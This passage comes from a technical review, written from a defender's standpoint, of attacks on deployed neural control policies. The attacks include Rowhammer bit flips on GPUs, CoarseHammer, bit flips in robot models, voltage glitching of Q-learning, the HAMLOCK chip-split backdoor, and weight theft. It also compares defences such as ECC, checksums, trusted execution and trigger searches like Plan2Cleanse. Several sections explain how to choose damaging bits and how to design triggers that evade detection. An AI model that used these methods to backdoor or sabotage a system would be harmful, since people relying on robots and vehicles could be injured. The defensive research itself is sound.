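| GDDR6 | RTX 3080 Mobile, A10, L4, L40 and newer workstation cards | No flips with GPUThor |
| GDDR6X | RTX 4090 | No flips with GPUThor |
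| GDDR7 | Recent graphics cards | No successful attack, according to Tom's Hardware |
| HBM2 | A30 data-centre card | No flips with GPUThor |
| LPDDR | NVIDIA Jetson boards | Not tested in these studies |

Memory type alone doesn't determine whether a card is vulnerable. The A10 has GDDR6 and belongs to the same generation as the vulnerable workstation cards, yet GPUThor caused no flips on it. Lin and colleagues suspect that some such cards have different built-in protection, which a more sophisticated attack might defeat. HBM2 isn't immune in principle, because earlier researchers used laboratory equipment to flip bits in it after about 20,000 activations.

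The lack of tests on Jetson boards is the most important gap for robots. NVIDIA included Jetson in its 2025 advice to enable ECC, according to TechSpot, but that doesn't show that anyone has flipped bits on one. The closest evidence is earlier work, mentioned by Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, that used a phone-type processor's built-in GPU to attack the LPDDR memory it shared with the main processor. Jetson boards share memory in a similar way.

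An attacker would also need to run a program on the board. That is unlikely on a delivery vehicle that runs only its maker's software, and more plausible on a robot whose owner installs other people's programs from an app store. Most microcontrollers have no DRAM, so Rowhammer doesn't affect them.

AMD also sells cards with GDDR6. AMD's *GPUHammer* (2025) lists them and says ECC will help protect against such bit flips, but reports no tests of its own.

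Many buyers may be most exposed before the policy reaches the vehicle. If a bit flip corrupts a weight while the buyer converts the policy on a rented GPU, the conversion tool could save the corrupted weight to the output file. The buyer might then sign that file and install it across a fleet, and restarting a vehicle would only reload the corrupted weight.

### How an attacker chooses the bits

Random flips in an 8-bit network usually do little damage. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, cite a 2019 study in which 11 to 17 chosen flips made image classifiers useless, while hundreds of random ones had little effect. The usual way to choose is gradient-ranked bit search. The attacker runs the network on a few sample inputs and calculates how strongly the output responds to each weight. Every possible flip then gets a score:

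predicted effect = g × Δw

Here g is the output's sensitivity to the weight, and Δw is how much the flip would change that weight. Suppose one flip changes a weight by 1.0 and another changes a different weight by 0.5, but the steering command is 100 times as sensitive to the second weight. The second flip is then 50 times as harmful. The lane-keeping policy has 8 million bits at 8-bit precision, and one gradient calculation is enough to score them all.

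The search requires the exact weights as they are stored in memory. If a policy is public and the buyer uses a standard conversion tool, an attacker can reproduce those weights and run the search without seeing the buyer's vehicle. If the buyer fine-tunes the policy and keeps the result private, a list calculated from the public version goes out of date.

The scarcity of weak cells also limits the attacker. At the rate GPUThor achieved on the A6000, about one bit in 75,000 can flip, so the lane-keeping policy's 1 megabyte would cover only about 110 weak cells at a time. The most harmful bits would probably not be in those cells, and an attacker might have to move the policy around in memory many times before they were. A driving model with billions of weights covers hundreds of thousands of weak cells, which gives the attacker many more bits to choose from.

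### An attack that doesn't need the weights

In November 2026, researchers described an attack that avoids the search altogether. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, start from the fact that quantisation leaves some numbers at high precision. In an image network, these are often the neurons' biases. A bias is often a 32-bit integer, so one flip can move it by up to 2.1 billion steps instead of 128. (The steps are smaller than those of the weights, but not by nearly enough to make up the difference.)

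In one image classifier, a random bit flip among the high-precision numbers cut accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while the median loss from a random flip in an 8-bit weight was zero. The CoarseHammer attack therefore targets the high-precision numbers, and any flip among them is enough. The attacker doesn't need weights, gradients or sample data, but must know the network's architecture, which is included in the download if the policy is public.

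Abumandour and colleagues tested six image and speech networks and four language models. Assuming the attacker could place bit flips freely, the attack reduced the networks to random guessing in 81.5% to 100% of runs, typically with no more than 24 flips. They then carried out the attack with real Rowhammer flips in a server's main memory, and every network's median accuracy fell to within 2.2 percentage points of random guessing. They didn't test the attack on a GPU.

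Fine-tuning gives little protection, because it changes the values of the high-precision numbers but not where they are. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned the six smaller networks for 50 rounds while flipping up to four bits per round. Four networks always ended up guessing at random, and the accuracy of the other two fell from over 94% to 16.4% and 24.6%.

Two of the smaller networks had 211,000 and 22,600 weights, so a network doesn't have to be large to be vulnerable. A lane-keeping policy with 8-bit weights and 32-bit biases would have the same weakness. But CoarseHammer can only make a network useless, so an attacker who wants to cause a hard left turn at a chosen moment would need a more precise method.

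### Robot policies with flipped bits

The most direct evidence about control comes from Gao and colleagues' August 2026 study of vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models have billions of weights and learn mainly by imitating demonstrations, so they are not standard DRL policies. The researchers also simulated the bit flips in software, changing the weights to the values that physical flips would have produced.

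The table shows how often the robot completed its task.

| Model and task | No flips | Chosen flips | Random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated short tasks | 88% | 0% with 3 flips | 80% with 300 flips |
| OpenVLA, simulated long tasks | 50% | 0% with 1 flip | Not tested |
| π0, simulated short tasks | 70% | 0% with about 100 flips | About the same with 300 flips |
| π0.5, simulated short tasks | 93% | 0% with 300 flips | 97% with 300 flips |
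| π0.5, real arm putting a block in a bowl | 14 of 20 | 0 of 20 with 100 flips | 16 of 20 with 100 flips |

A flipped weight affects every step until someone reloads the policy. Gao and colleagues describe the effect of the three OpenVLA flips on each command as modest, and attribute the failures to errors that build up over about 200 steps. Repetition probably matters, since the long tasks failed after a single flip. But the average change in a command was 0.105, and the commands averaged 0.169. An error that large could ruin many tasks even before it had much time to build up.

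The number of bit flips required depends on how the model produces its movements. OpenVLA calculates a movement directly and needed only a handful of flips. π0 and π0.5 start from random noise and refine it over several steps, and π0.5 needed hundreds. Most DRL policies also calculate the action directly, so they may be closer to OpenVLA, but this is a guess based on their design because the study included no DRL policy.

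The experiment with the real arm shows that altered weights can stop a physical robot from doing its job, but it's weaker evidence for bit search. Of the 100 chosen flips, 99 were in the layer that outputs the movements, and 96 changed a sign bit. The random flips were spread across the whole model and all eight bit positions. Random sign flips in the same output layer would have been a fairer comparison and might also have stopped the arm.

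Causing specific misbehaviour was harder. On recorded inputs, three bit flips reversed OpenVLA's command to open or close the gripper in 99% of steps and hardly affected the arm's movement. The researchers also tried to use bit flips to add a backdoor triggered by a checkerboard pattern, but the robot then failed even without the pattern. Such backdoors may be easier to add to image classifiers, as Lin and colleagues cite 2025 work by Li and others that reports adding one with a single flip.

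### What the defences cost and cover

| Defence | Main cost | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error correction (ECC) | About 6% of memory and up to 10% of speed | Single flips in weights, code and page tables | Several flips close together |
| An unshared GPU | The price of the whole card | Attacks by other customers | Malicious programs on the buyer's own machine |
| Checksum of all weights | Time for each check | Any changed weight | Altered code, and damage between checks |
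| Protection for a few layers | Small, once the buyer knows which layers matter | The most harmful flips in some models | Flips elsewhere, and altered code |

ECC is still worth using after GPUThor. On the A6000, it raised the time needed for a takeover from about a minute to four days. The attack also left traces, so an operator can watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, although Lin and colleagues found that the card's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. A buyer who rents a GPU should also check that ECC is on, because Lin and colleagues found in the GPUBreach study that two cloud providers left it off by default on A6000 and A4000 cards.

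Avoiding shared GPUs removes the simplest version of the threat. A dedicated GPU costs little for conversion and final testing, which are short jobs compared with training. The buyer still has to keep malicious files off the machine, because code in those files can attack the memory from inside it.

A checksum is a short value calculated from the weights. A program can recalculate it while the policy runs, compare it with a stored value and reload the policy if the two differ. For a model with 7 billion 8-bit weights, Gao and colleagues estimate that one check byte for every eight bytes would take up about 0.9 gigabytes. Verifying the check bytes would also take time. At the same ratio, the lane-keeping policy's 1 megabyte of weights would need about 125 kilobytes of check bytes, and an ordinary processor can check the weights in a few milliseconds.

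With one check per second, a corrupted policy could still drive a vehicle almost 14 metres at 50 km/h before a check detected the corruption. Checking before every steering command would shorten that to about 1.4 metres. A checksum of the weights would not detect GPUBreach's change to the cuBLAS library, and an attacker with full control of the computer could alter the check itself.

Protecting only some layers is meant for models too large to check in full. In OpenVLA, Gao and colleagues assumed perfect protection for one early layer with 3.1% of the weights, then let the attacker search the remaining weights again for bits to flip. The robot completed 90% of its tasks with no flips, 80% after three flips and 60% after 100. With a random 3% of the weights protected instead, it completed only 10% after three flips.

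It is hard to guess which layers to protect, so a buyer would have to run the attack on each model to find out. In a related model, protecting only the output layer did not change the number of bit flips needed, because the attacker switched to the early layer. In π0, protecting 14% of the part that generates movements also failed. For a policy as small as the lane-keeping one, checking every weight is simpler.

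## Physical tampering and untrusted chips on edge devices

Rowhammer requires running a program on the victim's computer. Someone who holds the device can instead disturb its power supply, read its storage or measure its power use, and can practise on one unit for weeks before attacking another. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this attacker from one with a laboratory, who can also open the chip's package and probe the circuits inside. The chip's maker can build a malicious circuit into every unit it sells.

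### Disturbing the power supply or the clock

A processor needs a steady voltage and enough time between clock ticks to finish each operation. Voltage glitching briefly disturbs the supply voltage, and clock glitching makes a tick arrive at the wrong moment. Either can make the processor skip an instruction or store a wrong number. Clock glitching requires access to the wiring that carries the clock signal, but its effects are easier to predict than those of voltage glitching.

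Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*, tried both methods on five kinds of Q-learning. In its basic form, Q-learning keeps a table with the expected return Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. A trained policy picks the action with the highest value. During learning, the device updates the table after every step:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α( r + γ max Q(s′, a′) )

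Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and "max" takes the best action available in that state. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the stored value.

The programs ran on a microcontroller with a clock speed of 7.37 MHz. A ChipWhisperer Husky, a commercial tool for this kind of research, produced the glitches and could time them to a fraction of a clock tick. The main task was Frozen Lake, in which an agent must cross a 16-square grid without falling into a hole. Only the "deep" version uses a neural network, which has 340 weights, compared with a million in the lane-keeping policy.

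| Kind of Q-learning | What the device stores | Faults during learning | Faults in a fixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | One table of 64 values | Wrong, infinite or undefined values | Wrong actions, some of them highly repeatable |
| Robust | One table of 64 values | The same kinds of fault | Wrong actions, as in the standard version |
| Resilient | Three copies of the table | Voting repaired faults in one copy, but 58 of 21,150 training runs ended with a changed table | Wrong actions, less consistently |
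| Linear | 16 to 64 weights | Very large or infinite weights | Wrong actions, mostly from glitches early in the calculation |
| Deep | 340 weights | All 340 weights undefined in the worst cases | Wrong actions in about 0.4% to 3% of attempts |

In the standard version, every part of the program was vulnerable to at least one of the two methods. Voltage glitches changed the reward, normally 0 or 1, to about 2.12. In 17 of 20 attempts, one setting made the agent take the action it currently rated highest instead of exploring. With the policy fixed, nine settings produced the action "up" in at least 92% of the runs that didn't crash.

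Robust Q-learning was no safer from glitches than standard Q-learning. It assumes that the environment may behave differently than in training, so each update gives some weight to the worst state the agent could end up in. This helps when ice is unexpectedly slippery, but a glitch corrupts the calculation itself, including the part that allows for the worst case. After training, the robust version picks actions with the same code as the standard one. A driving policy trained to tolerate altered sensor readings, such as CARRL, would probably be just as vulnerable.

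### One infinite value at a traffic light

Slooff and colleagues then tested a simulated intersection, where a controller used a table of 512 values to set the traffic lights and kept learning as it ran. They glitched the updates until one value became infinite, then stopped. The vehicles' total waiting time rose about 148-fold, from 133 to roughly 19,500 seconds, and the average queue grew from 7 vehicles to 35. The controller did not recover in 100 episodes, or about 23 days of simulated traffic, although less than 4% of the table was corrupt.

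This happens because, with α = 0.1, each update keeps 90% of the old value. An ordinary error therefore shrinks with every update, but an infinite value stays infinite. The controller also keeps preferring the light setting with the infinite value, however long the other queue grows. The "max" term in the update formula then spreads the infinity to any state from which the controller can reach the corrupted one.

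A similar difference appeared when the researchers used software to insert wrong weights into the linear version. Within 600 episodes, the agent recovered from 84 of the 127 finite errors that changed the policy, but from only 10 of 84 infinite or undefined values. A program could refuse to store such values with little extra computation, but Slooff and colleagues didn't test this defence, and a glitch might disable the check.

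### A policy that no longer learns

Most policies from outside suppliers probably stay fixed after delivery. With a fixed policy, a glitch in the calculation changes one action but doesn't change the stored weights, so the attacker has to repeat it to keep causing harm. None of 9,040 voltage glitches changed the traffic controller's choice in the main test, and nearly all crashed the device. Slooff and colleagues suggest that choosing between two actions takes only one comparison, which leaves little for a glitch to disrupt.

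The 148-fold result therefore gives little information about a lane-keeping policy with fixed weights. A buyer who doesn't need the vehicle to learn on the road can avoid that kind of damage by switching learning off. Damage from a glitch while the device copies the weights into memory at start-up might still last until the next restart, but the study did not cover this case.

### Three copies and a vote

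The resilient version uses triple redundancy, an old technique from reliability engineering. The device keeps three copies of the table and derives a proposed action from each. After every update, the program compares the three new values and overwrites one that differs from the other two. If a glitch turns 0.8 into infinity in one copy, the program restores the value from the other two.

On the traffic controller, the researchers glitched 200 updates of this version. The vote repaired all 72 faults that reached the table, and the other 128 glitches halted the device. A halted traffic controller is easy to notice and engineers can replace it, but halting the steering computer of a delivery vehicle moving at 50 km/h is itself dangerous.

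The vote also leaves several gaps:

- All three copies use the same reward, so a false reward produces the same wrong value three times and the vote accepts it.
- The voting program runs only once, and glitches aimed at it made the device erase correct values.
- An attacker might corrupt two copies during the same update, which nobody tested.

In Frozen Lake, the extra copies made learning take about three times as long and choosing an action 2.7 times as long. They also increased the table from 256 to 768 bytes, which hardly matters, but three copies of the lane-keeping policy would take 3 megabytes, more memory than many microcontrollers have.

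### How much help the attacker had

The researchers timed each attack by counting clock ticks from a signal that the microcontroller's program sent just before the targeted calculation. A normal device sends no such signal. They also knew the program's code and could read the table to confirm that it now held an infinite value.

Timing matters because the windows for a useful glitch are short. The glitches that produced positive infinity in the traffic controller fell into two windows of about 30 and 60 ticks, or roughly 4 and 8 millionths of a second. If the controller makes one decision every five seconds, a randomly timed glitch would land in one of these windows about once in 400,000 tries.

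A real attacker could do better than chance. Slooff and colleagues suggest practising on an identical unit, then timing the glitch from a visible event, such as a message to the device. For the deep version, a search of 10,000 attempts took four to eight hours, so practising is slow but feasible.

Researchers have glitched a commercial driving computer without its maker's help. According to Keysight (2024), the chip in Tesla's HW3 Autopilot computer checks the signatures of its software as it starts, and a research team attacked it with home-made voltage-glitching equipment. The team, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, presented the technical details in *Glitching AP4*. It extracted cryptographic secrets, according to *Voltage Glitching Puts Tesla's "Autopilot" Secrets on Display, Claim Researchers*. Glitching the start-up check may be more useful to an attacker than glitching individual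 steering commands, because anyone who gets past the check could in principle install an altered policy that then runs without further glitches.

### A backdoor split between the model and the chip

Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025), in *HAMLOCK*, describe what a dishonest maker of custom chips could do. The attack starts with a switch neuron like InfrectroRL's, but moves the rest of the path to the output into the chip:

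1. The attacker edits the neuron so that its output is unusually high when the patch is in the image. The rest of the network ignores the difference.
2. A small circuit watches a few bits of that neuron's output.
3. When those bits show a high value, a second circuit adds a large amount to the score of the attacker's chosen answer.

On an ordinary computer, the edited model therefore gives the right answer even when the trigger is present. The buyer might download an edited model or send a clean one to the chip maker, who edits it before installation.

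Amgain and colleagues tested seven combinations of image classifier and dataset. With the malicious circuits, the trigger worked 100% of the time. A version that monitors three neurons in different layers worked 93% to 100% of the time. Without the circuits, the trigger worked at most 0.6% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by no more than 2.8 percentage points.

Two detectors that look for suspicious activity inside the network did no better than chance on these models, although they caught at least 81% of triggered images when the whole backdoor was in the weights. Two other detectors that examined the complete system, including the circuits, also failed, but this is less informative because they mostly missed the ordinary backdoor too.

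The claim that nobody could find the circuits is weaker, because Amgain and colleagues relied on chip-design software and ran no detection tests on hardware. They estimated that the circuits added at most 0.1% to the chip's area and usually less than 0.1% to its power use. In the most compact design, however, the three-neuron version added 3.4% to power use, which careful measurement might reveal.

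A circuit can also delay the backdoor by counting images. At ten images per second, a 24-bit counter could keep the backdoor inactive for the first 19 days of driving, longer than many buyers would test. Amgain and colleagues propose such delays but tested only combinations of two patches, where the circuit can activate the backdoor only when both are present.

The study excludes commercial GPUs and CPUs, arguing that they don't suit the tight power limits of edge devices. It therefore offers no direct evidence on whether NVIDIA's Jetson and DRIVE computers, which are common in robots and cars, are safe. The maker of a general-purpose chip usually doesn't know which network a customer will run. For this attack, it would also need control of the conversion software to ensure that the edited neuron runs on the altered part of the chip.

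Nobody has tried HAMLOCK on a control policy. The method should carry over to a policy that chooses between "left", "straight" and "right", since raising one score is enough to change the choice. For a policy that outputs a steering angle, the second circuit would have to change the angle itself.

### Stealing the weights

An attacker can copy the weights directly if the device stores them unencrypted or its maker left a debugging port open. Otherwise, the attacker can try to work them out from the processor's power use or radio emissions. Multiplying by different weights takes slightly different amounts of power. The attacker records many runs, predicts how the power should vary from run to run for each possible value of a weight (only 256 for an 8-bit weight), and keeps the value that fits best.

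This is much harder for a whole network. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) studied the kind of embedded GPU used in robots and found that the number of recordings needed grows exponentially with the number of layers, while the number of weights seemed to matter little. An earlier attack, CSI-NN, could recover the weights of some networks, but according to the 2026 study, no known attack had extracted every layer of a realistic trained model from an edge device. A lane-keeping policy with three hidden layers may be easier to steal than a deep driving model.

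*Kraken* (2026) points out that if the buyer fine-tuned a public model by training only a small LoRA add-on, an attacker needs to extract only the add-on's weights. The study also picked up radio leakage from an RTX 4090 running a language model without placing the probe right next to the card, but this showed only that the signal exists. Malicious hardware or software could also send the weights out itself. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (2025) describes a way to hide them in a device's normal wireless transmissions.

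An attacker who steals the weights from one vehicle gains white-box access to the policy on every other vehicle that runs it, which helps with both sensor attacks and bit flips. If the policy is already public, stealing the weights gives the attacker nothing new.

Oesch and colleagues advise fleet operators to assume that someone will eventually extract a policy. One idea is to give each vehicle a slightly different policy, but attacks often carry over between separately trained networks, so it is unclear how much this would help. Another is to regularly change the weights without changing the network's output. In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the output the same. If the device does this to many neurons every time it starts, a thief can't combine recordings from different days as easily. However, rounding can change the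 output of a quantised policy, and the hash of the weights changes each time, so a simple signature check would fail.

Masking gives stronger protection by splitting each number into random parts, so that no single measurement reveals it. In one set of designs that Oesch and colleagues cite, masking multiplied a combined measure of chip area and delay by 4.7 to 5.4.

### Trusted execution and attestation

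Many processors can set aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that software outside it can't read or change. In attestation, the protected area signs a statement of which software and weights are installed on the device. A proof of execution adds a signed statement that this software ran to the end and produced a particular output.

Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *VECODI*, built both protections for a microcontroller with Arm's TrustZone-M. The chip's secure side has only 64 kilobytes of memory, too little for their 76-kilobyte image classifier. Their design keeps the network in ordinary memory and changes who may access it:

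1. The model's provider installs the program and the model, with the secret layers encrypted. The secure side stores a hash and the decryption key.
2. Before use, the secure side recalculates the hash, refuses to continue if anything has changed, and decrypts the secret layers into memory that it has locked.
3. For each run, it blocks interruptions by other software and starts the program, which reads the camera and runs the network.
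4. It locks the memory again and signs the output together with the identity of the program and model and a counter that prevents reuse of old proofs.

Because the program reads the camera directly, malware elsewhere on the device can't substitute another image. The protected run took 1,161.76 milliseconds, 0.83 milliseconds (0.07%) longer than an unprotected one. The secure side contains 1,523 lines of code and would need 34,865 to hold the whole image-recognition program, so it has far fewer places for mistakes.

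Signing a proof takes another 230 milliseconds. The lane-keeping vehicle needs a command every 100 milliseconds, so this board couldn't prove every command. It would be too slow to steer the vehicle even without the protection. Blocking interruptions for more than a second would also be risky on a machine that must react to other sensors. A faster chip could sign an occasional proof, perhaps once a minute.

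The design by Kiri and colleagues protects against malware and against someone who copies the device's storage. It excludes power measurements, glitches, hardware changes and attempts to shut the device down. Such attacks have defeated trusted execution before. Oesch and colleagues cite two, CLKSCREW and Plundervolt, in which software misused the processor's power controls to cause faults in the protected area. Kiri and colleagues also trust the model's provider, so a policy that arrives with a backdoor would still receive valid proofs.

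### What each kind of hardware offers

| Protection | Microcontroller | Embedded GPU board | Server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against malicious software | TrustZone-M on some chips, with little secure memory | TrustZone on the main processor; the GPU may be outside it | Protected areas in some processors and in NVIDIA's H100 GPU |
| Evidence of what ran | Proofs as in Kiri and colleagues' design, if the task allows the delay | Must cover the GPU as well as the processor | Available for whole models on suitable hardware |
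| Against glitches | Redundant copies or repeated calculations, at a high cost in time | Signature checks at start-up, which glitching can defeat | Mainly locked doors and guards |
| Against theft by measurement | Masking, if the chip has capacity to spare | Masking is costly; a deep network is itself an obstacle | Mainly distance from the machine |

A buyer who commissions a custom chip can add protection that other buyers lack. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) describes on-chip monitors that check each layer's activity for signs of corrupted weights. The monitors detected up to 98% of attacks on image networks and 74% to 95% on language models. They add less than 4% to the chip's area and about 10% to the running time, but nobody has tested them on a control policy. The buyer would also have to trust the chip's maker, whose cooperation the HAMLOCK attack requires.

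Protection for an ordinary robot or delivery vehicle should start with the cheapest measures, which are encrypting the stored policy, closing the debugging ports and giving each unit its own keys. If 300 vehicles share one key, an attacker who extracts it from one vehicle can impersonate all of them.

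## Testing a supplied policy for backdoors before deployment

A buyer can drive a policy for a long time without meeting its trigger. If the trigger arises by chance once in a million steps, the probability of meeting it at least once in n steps is

P = 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ

A test of 100,000 steps, or almost three hours at ten images per second, has about a 9.5% chance of including this trigger. A 95% chance takes about three million steps, or three and a half days of non-stop driving. A fast simulator can run that many, but a supplier can choose a far rarer trigger, such as a particular pattern of greys on a three-by-three patch. If the nine pixels were independent and took each of 256 brightness levels equally often, that pattern would appear once in about 5 × 10²¹ images. Real pixels aren't independent, so some patterns are much more common, but the supplier can avoid those.

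The tester also has to recognise the trigger's effect as the work of a backdoor. If a driving policy steers into a ditch once, after three days of testing, the crash looks like an ordinary mistake.

In a control experiment, Chen and colleagues ran backdoored policies without the trigger in five simulated settings, with 500 runs of up to 1,000 episodes in each, and the hidden behaviour never appeared. A buyer therefore has to search for the trigger or examine the network itself.

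### Reconstructing the trigger and retraining the policy

Neural Cleanse, the patch search for image classifiers, doesn't work directly on a steering policy, which has no classes. But a trigger usually lowers the policy's return, so a similar search can look for the patch that does the most damage:

1. The buyer pastes a random patch into the policy's observations.
2. A program uses the network's gradients to adjust the patch so that it does more harm.
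3. If a small patch causes an unusually large loss, the buyer treats it as a suspected trigger.
4. The buyer retrains the policy with the patch in view and normal rewards, so that it learns to ignore the patch.

Two defences for reinforcement learning, BIRD (2023) and SHINE (2024), build on this idea. According to Chen and colleagues, SHINE reconstructs the patch and retrains the policy to suppress its effect, while BIRD restricts neuron activity during fine-tuning to disable the neurons that respond to the backdoor. Both need the policy's weights, so a buyer who has only an interface can't use them. BIRD also needs observations known to be free of triggers. SHINE doesn't, but it is designed for environments where the trigger already appears, so it suits a buyer investigating an incident better than one testing a new delivery.

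Independent tests have supported BIRD but not SHINE. Chen and colleagues found that BIRD worked well in Pong, where they ended each episode at the first point. With the trigger present, a backdoored policy averaged 0.03 on a scale from −1 (always loses the point) to 1, and BIRD raised this to 0.96. In tests for *BehaviorGuard* (2026), a defence that monitors a policy while it runs, policies repaired with BIRD averaged 404 to 478 points in Breakout, compared with 445 for the original policy. Chen and colleagues couldn't reproduce SHINE's published results, even after using its official code and exchanging several emails with its first author.

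Chen and colleagues' results for BIRD call for caution because the reported averages and spreads are exactly the same with and without the trigger, in both Pong and Breakout. Separate experiments are unlikely to agree that closely, so one set of figures may be a copy of the other.

### How InfrectroRL survived both repairs

Vyas and colleagues used SHINE and BIRD to repair policies with two kinds of backdoor. TrojDRL inserts a backdoor by poisoning the training, while InfrectroRL changes a few neurons of a trained policy so that they respond to a trigger. The table shows the average return of the repaired policies when the trigger is visible.

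| Game | Defence | TrojDRL policy | InfrectroRL policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | SHINE | 20.9 | −20.4 |
| Pong | BIRD | 20.0 | −19.9 |
| Breakout | SHINE | 330 | 5.0 |
| Breakout | BIRD | 275 | 16.9 |
| Space Invaders | SHINE | 545 | 190 |
| Space Invaders | BIRD | 548 | 263.5 |

A game of Pong ends at 21 points, so the repaired TrojDRL policies won nearly every point and the InfrectroRL policies lost nearly every point. The failure was less complete in Space Invaders, where an untampered policy scores about 600 and the InfrectroRL policy's best episode under BIRD reached 620.

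Vyas and colleagues attribute the defences' failure to their focus on observations and recommend examining neuron activity instead. A more specific explanation, which they didn't test, is that the switch passes no gradient while it is off, so ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change it and a gradient search for the trigger would have no gradient to follow.

The experiment measured only returns, so it's unclear whether either method flagged the InfrectroRL policies as suspicious. A warning alone would have been useful, because a buyer can usually replace an edited copy with the original file.

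### An opponent trained to make the policy fail

Patch reconstruction is poorly suited to triggers that consist of another agent's movements. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) handles this case by training an opponent against the supplied policy, which stays frozen. The opponent's reward is the negative of the policy's reward, and training runs in several randomised copies of the simulator at once. If the opponent finds a sequence of moves that makes the policy's performance collapse, the buyer treats the sequence as a trigger and fine-tunes the policy to withstand it. The buyer can run the search with only the ability to play against the policy, but needs the policy's weights to fine-tune it.

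For the delivery vehicle, the opponent could be a simulated car that earns a reward whenever the vehicle leaves its lane. This car might learn to send the vehicle into the ditch by braking twice and drifting left. It might also learn to ram the vehicle out of its lane, so the buyer has to limit what the opponent may do and judge whether each failure is reasonable given the opponent's actions.

The opponent learns by trial and error, so it has trouble finding a trigger sequence that has no effect until it is complete. A car that brakes once gains nothing from it and may learn to do something else. Chen and colleagues search for the sequence without training an opponent. They argue that this takes fewer simulated steps and is less likely to get stuck on a sequence that does only moderate harm.

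### Plan2Cleanse's search for trigger sequences

Plan2Cleanse treats the hunt for a trigger as a planning problem. It looks for the sequence of opponent actions a₁, …, a_T that maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ (−rₜ) ], summed from t = 1 to t = T

where rₜ is the supplied policy's reward. The method is an adapted form of Monte Carlo tree search, which many game-playing programs use. Each branch of the tree is one possible action by the opponent, and the search repeats four steps:

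1. It starts at a chosen state and follows branches until it reaches the edge of the explored tree.
2. It adds a new opponent action. With a fixed probability this action is random. Otherwise, the search picks one that lies closer to the most harmful action tried so far than to any other tried action.
3. The simulator plays the action, the supplied policy responds, and the game continues for a set number of steps.
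4. The search updates the score of every action on the path from the results.

The update for an action a in state s is

Q(s, a) ← −r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, and "max" takes the most harmful action tried there. Suppose a car ahead brakes once and nothing happens. If it then brakes again, the vehicle crashes, which scores 10, and if it accelerates, the score is 0. With γ = 0.99, the first braking scores 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, whereas averaging over the two continuations would give only 4.95. Taking the maximum makes sense because an attacker needs only one sequence that works.

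Finally, the buyer replays the highest-scoring sequences to check that they reliably cause a failure. The definition of failure depends on the task. It is a fall for a humanoid robot and, for a four-legged robot called Ant, a return far below what the policy earns against 500 random sequences.

Chen and colleagues trained ten backdoored policies for each of these robots, which race an opponent to a goal. They also trained policies that connect phones to base stations and set their power in a simulated mobile network. The trigger in the network is a sequence of signal measurements from a malicious phone. The table shows the share of 500 searches that found at least one working trigger within 1,000 episodes.

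| Setting | Random actions | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Ant | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Network, trigger nearly always works | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Network, trigger works fairly often | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Network, trigger rarely works | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

The largest gain, 61.4 percentage points, was in the last row. Plan2Cleanse also needed fewer simulated steps per trigger, 46 instead of 765 for Humanoid and 384 instead of 1,296 for Ant. But PolicyCleanse improves with more time, and its paper reports about 80% for Humanoid after 3,000 episodes.

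The Ant results are weaker evidence for the search than the percentages suggest, because those backdoors were easy to set off. Random movements found a trigger in more than half of the runs. In the hardest network case, the results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17.8 points. Repeating a search once when it succeeds 73.5% of the time would raise the success rate to 93% if the attempts were independent, but they may not be, because some policies are probably harder to search than others.

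Any search of this kind could mistake an ordinary weakness for a backdoor. Chen and colleagues ran the procedure on clean policies and found no triggers. They also found that the recovered sequences and the real triggers resembled each other much more than either resembled normal play. Even if a sequence turned out to be an ordinary weakness, a buyer would want to know about it.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss rare triggers. It works best when part of the trigger already does some harm, because that harm guides the search to the rest. A supplier could train the policy to behave perfectly until the last action of the trigger sequence, perhaps by rewarding normal behaviour after incomplete triggers. The search would then do little better than random guessing. With five possible actions per step, a ten-step trigger is one of almost ten million possible sequences.

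Plan2Cleanse needs a simulator and can find only triggers that the simulator can produce. If the buyer's simulator has no stickers on road signs, for example, the search will never test the policy with one.

Plan2Cleanse uses a different procedure for image patches in Atari games. It divides each image into 49 squares and covers them one at a time. If only one square changes the policy's action when covered, that square gets a vote. The square with the most votes across images is the suspected location of the trigger. With four patch designs, 70% to 94% of the votes went to the correct square. But about one in ten images already contained the trigger, so the procedure only had to locate it. A buyer testing a policy before deployment has no such images unless someone supplies them.

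### Replanning around a known trigger

Plan2Cleanse can also protect a policy without changing its weights. During operation, a program compares each of the opponent's actions with the trigger sequences from the search. If the action is close to one of them, the program pauses the supplied policy and plans a replacement:

1. It runs many short simulations from the current state.
2. In the first few steps of each one, it adds random noise to the policy's actions, which gives it alternatives to compare. After that, the policy acts normally.
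3. It adds up the discounted rewards of each simulation over the planning horizon, which was four steps for Humanoid.
4. It carries out the first action with the highest estimated return.

The policy's own choice remains among the candidates. When no known trigger is near, the program does nothing, so ordinary performance stays the same.

In Humanoid, the backdoored policy won 34.7% of its races when the opponent used the trigger. Replanning raised this to 53.3%, and fine-tuning with PolicyCleanse raised it to 39.7%. A policy that had never had a backdoor won 47.0%, less than the replanned one, so part of replanning's gain probably comes from planning ahead in a simulator, which would also help a clean policy. In Ant, PolicyCleanse did better than replanning, with a win rate of 40.3% compared with 31.3%. In the mobile network, replanning restored the data rate to at least 11.5 gigabytes per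 second, close to the 12.1 of an untampered policy.

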